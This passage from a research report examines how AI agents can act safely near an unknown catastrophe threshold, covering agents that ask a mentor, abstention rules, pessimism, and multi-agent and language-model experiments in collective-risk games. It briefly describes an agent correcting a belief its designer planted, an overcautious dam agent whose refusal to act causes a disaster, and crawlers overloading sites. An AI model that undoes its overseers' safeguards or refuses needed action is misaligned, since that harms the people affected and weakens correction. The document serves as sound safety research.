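The second theorem is more encouraging. It shows that if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern that a standard algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, the agent can also learn it when mistakes are catastrophic. The agent uses such an algorithm to predict what the mentor would do, and asks the mentor whenever the situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the predicted action. The algorithm makes few mistakes, and asking limits the harm each one can do. As the number of decisions grows, both the extra risk and the share of decisions on which the agent asks fall to zero.

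The agent's rate of asking and its extra risk both fall slowly if describing a situation takes many numbers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if one number is enough, an agent that makes a million decisions asks about 10% of the time and has an extra risk of 1%. If it takes ten numbers, these figures rise to 72% and 52%.

An appendix covers a case very close to an impact limit. Situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the mentor does one thing below some point and another above it, such as approving plans up to an impact of 50 and rejecting the rest. Over T decisions, the agent asks at most 5g questions, and its extra risk is at most

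4LT / g²,

where the designer chooses g. With L at 1 and a million decisions, 100,000 questions keep the extra risk to 1%.

A catastrophe threshold seems to violate the assumption behind this result. If the threshold is at 60, an impact of 59 is safe and an impact of 61 is disastrous, so an agent that applies what it learned about the first to the second makes a fatal mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar case in which the risk of cancer jumps when a spot on an X-ray is larger than 3 mm. The paper replies that spots just below and just above 3 mm aren't really similar, so a good description would place them far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this full description, but it does need to recognize when a situation is unfamiliar, which is hard when nobody knows where the jump is.

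The assumption also holds if the mentor keeps a safety margin, though the smaller the margin, the less the agent can do on its own. If the threshold is at 60 and the mentor approves nothing above 50, every harmful plan is at least 10 units from any plan the mentor approved. Those 10 units are a tenth of the line, so the assumption holds with L at 10, and keeping the extra risk to 1% takes up to about 320,000 questions. If the mentor approves plans up to 59, L is 100, and the agent may have to ask about all one million.

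In the 2024 model, only catastrophes count, so an agent that knew of a safe way to do nothing would never need to do anything else. The 2025 paper adds ordinary rewards in a world where some actions have irreversible effects. It proves that, under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward also approaches the mentor's while its questions become rare. This works because the agent doesn't know in advance which mistakes are irreversible, so it has to stay close to what the mentor would do to avoid every possible catastrophe. Staying close also earns it most of the mentor's reward.

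### Abstaining when there is nobody to ask

There may be too many agents for each one to have a human mentor. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an agent that can only act or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0. Acting earns at most 1 and can lose any amount, but the reward for acting changes by at most L for each unit of distance between situations. The agent knows that acting is worthwhile in one familiar situation, and it measures how unfamiliar another situation is by its distance from the familiar one.

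Caution is necessary when the distances vary so widely that their average is infinite. An agent that always acts in the first round, however unfamiliar the situation, can then have an infinite expected loss. But caution stops helping if every situation is very far from the familiar one, because no agent can do well in that case. Acting might earn 1 every time or lose an enormous amount. The agent can find out which only by taking the risk, because abstaining, unlike asking for help, gives it no information.

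Liaw and Plaut's algorithm lies between these extremes. It defines a trusted region around the familiar situation, and inside this region the agent acts unless it already has evidence that acting is harmful. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds ahead. If situations come at random from an unchanging source, the agent's average shortfall compared with the best possible choices falls to zero.

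The method suits dangers that get worse gradually, because the agent's mistakes while learning are acceptable only if the losses are limited. At a distance of 3 from the familiar situation, with L at 2, acting loses less than 6. But if crossing a catastrophe threshold loses a million units within a single unit of impact, L must be at least a million, and an agent willing to risk only 10 units could not trust any situation more than 0.00001 units from a familiar one.

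### Where pessimism fails

All these designs depend on the low end of the agent's belief, which has the least evidence behind it. The first example assumed a normal distribution centered on 60 with a standard deviation of 10, which led the agent to stop at 37. That distribution puts half of the probability between 53 and 67. A distribution with the same middle half but fatter tails (Student's t with three degrees of freedom) would lead the agent to stop at 20. Evidence about the middle of the range can do little to show which distribution is right.

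Pessimism also doesn't protect against a possibility that the agent has ruled out. If the agent is certain that the threshold is above 40, it will go to 40 even under the worst-case rule, wherever the threshold really is. The theorems of Cohen and Hutter and of Bengio and colleagues also require the agent or guardrail to give the truth some weight from the start. Cohen and Hutter reply that their list of models can be broad enough to include almost anything, but that breadth also makes the agent impossible to compute. A simpler solution is to widen the range of possible thresholds, but the agent soon goes back to stopping at 1.

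Pessimism about one danger can make an agent reckless about another. In the earlier example, an agent at an impact of 20 stayed there if the chance that it had already triggered a catastrophe was below 20%, and otherwise went to 100 to collect what it could. If its best estimate is 10%, it should stay, but a pessimistic rule that makes it act as if the figure were 30% sends it to 100. The designer can avoid this by applying the pessimism only to the risk that the agent's own next steps would add. But the agent may then ignore dangers that it could prevent. For example, an agent that controls a dam may refuse to open the gates because it is unsure what the water will do downstream, and the dam may burst as a result.

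When every plan looks equally disastrous, Cohen and Hutter's agent asks its mentor what to do. This is a good solution if the mentor knows more than the agent and can respond in time. Otherwise, the agent has to compare the dangers, which requires a realistic estimate of each.

A designer could convince the agent that the threshold is lower than the evidence suggests instead of using a cautious rule. The resulting margin is a form of manufactured uncertainty. A capable agent has good reason to correct the belief, and the margin disappears when it does. Suppose the designer trains the agent to think that the threshold is around 40, with a standard deviation of 5, so that a 1% cap stops it at 28. If the agent then finds four independent estimates of 60, each with a standard deviation of 5, its estimate rises to 56 and the same cap lets it go to 51.

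A cautious rule doesn't require the agent to believe anything false. The agent can accept that the threshold is probably around 60 and still stop at 37. Its margin shrinks as it learns, but only as far as the evidence justifies. In Cohen and Hutter's design, some of the caution is permanent. The true model and its altered copy make the same predictions about everything the agent could observe before the event, so the agent can never rule out that the first step beyond precedent would be ruinous.

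## When several agents share one unknown threshold

So far this report has considered a single agent, but many agents may push toward the same threshold. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mentions web crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and knocked some of them offline. Each crawler's demand may have been tolerable on its own, but the total was too much for those sites.

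Uncertainty that would restrain a single agent can fail to restrain a group, because each agent keeps the whole gain from its own next step while everyone bears the added risk.

### Ten agents, one threshold

Suppose ten agents can each have an impact of up to 10, and a catastrophe happens if their combined impact passes a threshold. Each agent gains 1 per unit of its own impact and keeps its gains. If a catastrophe happens, each agent loses 20.

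If the agents all know that the threshold is at 60 and each is at 6, none of them wants to go further, because any one of them can push the whole group past it. An agent that went to 10 would gain 4 and lose 20.

Now suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 80, and that each of the ten agents has an impact of 4. If one agent goes to 10, the combined impact rises to 46, which has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. That agent gains 6 and has an expected loss of 3, so it goes to 10. The other nine do the same, because each extra unit gains an agent 1 and adds at most 0.5 to its expected loss, whatever the others do. With all ten at 10, the catastrophe is certain, and each agent ends up with −10 instead of 4.

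A single agent in charge of all ten would stop at 40, because under the stopping rule it would weigh a gain of 1 against an expected loss of 5. The ten separate agents face the same odds, but each counts only a tenth of the loss.

| Where the threshold could be | Expected cost of the next unit to the agent that takes it | Expected cost to all ten | Highest combined impact at which all ten will hold back |
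|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 200 | 60 |
| 55 to 65 | 2 | 20 | 55 |
| 40 to 80 | 0.5 | 5 | none, they go to 100 |
| 20 to 100 | 0.25 | 2.5 | none, they go to 100 |

With these numbers, restraint fails once the range is wider than 20 (the loss to each agent divided by its gain per unit), because each agent then gains by going further even when all the others hold back. In a narrower range, the agents still have to trust each other. If nine of them go to 10, the tenth can't prevent the catastrophe and may as well go too.

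A designer who controls all ten agents can fix this. If each agent counts the loss to the whole group, 200 instead of 20, they can all stop at 40. The designer can also give each agent its own cutoff of 4, with a penalty of more than 6 for exceeding it. Any cap on risk has to cover the group as well, because ten agents that are each allowed to add 1% to the chance of catastrophe can together add 10%. These measures are hard to apply when the agents belong to different companies.

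### Students buying poker chips

*Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* (Barrett, 2013) applied this reasoning to countries. If they know where a climate threshold lies and crossing it would be bad enough, "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". A treaty then only has to help them coordinate.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the theory on 500 students in groups of ten. Players paid to avoid a catastrophe, as countries do when they cut emissions. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned each group member €0.05. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, the catastrophe happened and every member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution,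 neither of which was binding. When the threshold was uncertain, a computerized wheel picked it after the players had bought their chips.

An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 it earns them. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range, one more chip lowers the buyer's expected loss by €15 divided by the width of the range, so buying is worthwhile for them only if the range is at most 15.8 chips wide. With a range from 100 to 200, an expensive chip saves its buyer €0.15 on average and saves the ten players €1.50 in total.

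The average threshold was 150 throughout, and ten groups played each version.

| Threshold | Chips bought by the average group | Players who bought at least what they had pledged | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 151 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 154 | 80% | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | 117 | 55% | none |
| 135 to 165 | 113 | 46% | none |
| 100 to 200 | 77 | 18% | none |

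The six other groups in the 145 to 155 version had a 30% to 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the three versions with wider ranges, 29 of the 30 groups had no chance, and the other had a 7% chance.

The collapse between the second and third rows is striking because the two conditions differ so little. With a threshold of at most 160, the players needed to buy only 16 chips each to be completely safe, one more than when the threshold was known to be 150. They saw this, and 64% pledged exactly 16, but only 33% bought that many. They still bought far more than the zero that the theory predicts, partly because the first ten chips were cheap.

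The results for 150 and for 100 to 200 come from an experiment Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2012. They also found that cooperation didn't suffer when players knew the threshold but were unsure how much they would lose by missing it. The worked game suggests why. If each agent is equally likely to lose 10 or 30 in a catastrophe, an agent at a known threshold still expects to lose 20 by crossing it.

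The limit of 15.8 on how much uncertainty a group can tolerate depends on the payoffs. If each player had stood to lose €150, the limit would have been 158, and even the widest range in the experiment would have fallen within it. A group of AI agents might therefore hold back despite wide uncertainty if each one has a great deal of its own to lose.

### Learning more halfway through

In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six play a game over ten rounds, so that players could see what the others were doing. Each player started with $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common account each round. If the account ended up below the threshold, everyone lost 90% of what they had left. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, while others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Two more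 sets of groups started with the wide range and unexpectedly received a narrower one before round 6.

| What the groups knew | Average total paid | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $101 | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

Only the narrower of the two warnings raised contributions significantly. With ten groups in each row, the rise from 30% to 70% could be due to chance.

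In this experiment, wide uncertainty seems to have made a high target unattractive more than it made people selfish, so much of the gap between 90% and 30% may not be a failure of cooperation. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, a group that cooperated perfectly and cared only about its average payoff would have paid about $107, because more safety wasn't worth the price. Six players who each looked after themselves would have paid about $11 in total. The real groups paid $101, so they came close to the best they could do together.

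Groups may do worse when they don't know how likely each possible threshold is. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and uncertainty did the most harm when players didn't know these odds. But *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* cites another study that found no significant difference between known and unknown odds.

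### Staying at a level known to be safe

A group that already knows one safe level is in a better position. *Threatening thresholds?* (Diekert, 2017) models several users of a resource, such as an underground reservoir, that refills every period unless their total use exceeds an unknown threshold, in which case it is permanently lost. The users know that their current total is safe because the resource has kept refilling.

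Diekert shows that such a group can settle into one of two patterns. In the aggressive pattern, everybody immediately takes as much as possible, because saving a resource that the others are about to destroy is pointless. In the cautious pattern, the users either stay at the level they know is safe or increase their use once and stay at the new level if the resource survives. Increasing use in small steps would delay the benefit without being any safer overall.

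Whether the users stay at the known safe level depends on how high it is. In Diekert's example, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that range. Each user's benefit rises with the square root of what they take, and benefits one period later count for 80% as much. A sole user stays at the safe level if it is at least 38. Five users stay if it is at least 53, and ten stay if it is at least 64.

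If ten users know that 70 is safe, they can all stay there, as a sole user would. If they know only that 40 is safe, they go straight to 83 even under the cautious pattern, with a 72% chance of destroying the resource, whereas a sole user would stay at 40. If the known safe level is below 20, the cautious pattern disappears and they use everything. Patience helps a good deal, since ten users who value benefits one period later at 95% of present benefits stay at any known safe level from 43 upward.

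The ten agents in the other game wouldn't stay at 40, although they knew it was safe, because they stood to lose too little. They kept their gains and lost a fixed 20, but would have needed to face a loss of at least 40 each to stay. Diekert's users, by contrast, lose everything they could have taken from the resource in the future, so a higher safe level gives them more reason to protect it.

A group of AI agents could coordinate this way if they shared a system that each expected to need for a long time and could see their combined impact. An agent that will be shut down after the current task has no long-term use of the system to protect. Coordination also requires each user to expect caution from the others, though this expectation needn't be strong. Diekert finds that with ten users, over a wide range of safe levels, holding back is the better choice even for a user who sees a 50% chance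 that all the others will take as much as they can.

### Language models that contribute the same at any risk

All these predictions assume that agents weigh gains against risks. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested whether language models do so in a game very similar to the one used by Hurlstone and colleagues. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 units in total, everyone loses all their remaining units with probability p. The players know both the target and p.

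If the group reaches the target by equal shares, each player keeps 20. If no one contributes, each player keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Contributing therefore makes sense only if the risk p is at least 50%.

Huynh and colleagues had six copies of the same model play together at eleven levels of risk. They also tried a version with more neutral wording in which they told each model that only its own final payoff mattered. The table gives the average contribution per player.

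| Model | Risk 0% | Risk 10% | Risk 90% | Own payoff only, risk 0% | Own payoff only, 10% | Own payoff only, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

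Without the added goal, four of the five models contributed about an equal share of the target at every risk level above zero, and three of those four also did so at zero risk. Human groups playing by the same rules in an earlier experiment reached the target half the time when the risk was 90% and never when it was 10%.

A strong dislike of risk could explain why a player contributes 20 to avoid a 10% chance of losing everything, but not why a player contributes when the risk is zero. Stating the goal mostly stopped the zero-risk contributions, so some models may have thought the game was about reaching the target. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna went from a small contribution at low risk to a full share at high risk.

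This is more puzzling because the models usually answered correctly when asked about payoffs. In separate calls during the game, Huynh and colleagues asked which would pay more on average, contributing 2 every round and reaching the target or contributing nothing and missing it. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84% of the time. At a risk of 10%, contributing nothing pays more, and the three models answered this correctly 97% of the time in the first half of the game. The players they were answering for still contributed 20.1 on average at that risk, compared with 20.3 at a risk of 90%.

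The models responded to one another, but not always sensibly. When grouped with five scripted players who never contributed, Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 kept contributing even after it was arithmetically impossible for the group to reach the target. Groups that aimed for exactly the 120 needed also had no margin for an unreliable member, even when everyone knew the threshold. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but when one Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, largely because Qwen3-235B usually contributed nothing in the last round.

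One therefore can't predict these models' behavior from the payoffs, or even from the models' own correct account of the payoffs. A designer who doubled the loss from a catastrophe and expected more caution might see no change. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies theoretical agents that pay to learn the risk and then contribute only if it is high enough. The language models got this information for free and mostly used it only to tell zero risk from positive risk.

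Equal shares may not last either if users copy whichever agents earn the most. Willis and colleagues had three models write strategies for a similar game, in which half the group must contribute, and then simulated this copying among 512 users. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up worse off, even though the threshold was known.

Huynh and colleagues chose models that companies might run in large numbers, and stronger models may respond more to risk. That wouldn't necessarily help the group, because in some other games models that reason more also free-ride more.

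The study varied the risk but not the threshold's location, so it doesn't show whether uncertainty about the location makes language models more or less careful. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (Ilami and Heydari, 2026) includes a game in which ten copies of a small model must jointly clear a threshold, but it varies how much the agents see of one another's past choices. Seeing more tended to lower the group's payoff.

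Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment would be easy to repeat with language models, because the group size, the number of rounds and the amounts are already the same. If the models still shared contributions equally, each of the six might contribute 20 towards the average threshold of 120, whether the range ran from 108 to 132 or from 0 to 240. The group would then have an even chance of catastrophe in both cases, although in the narrow range another 2 units from each player would have removed the risk.
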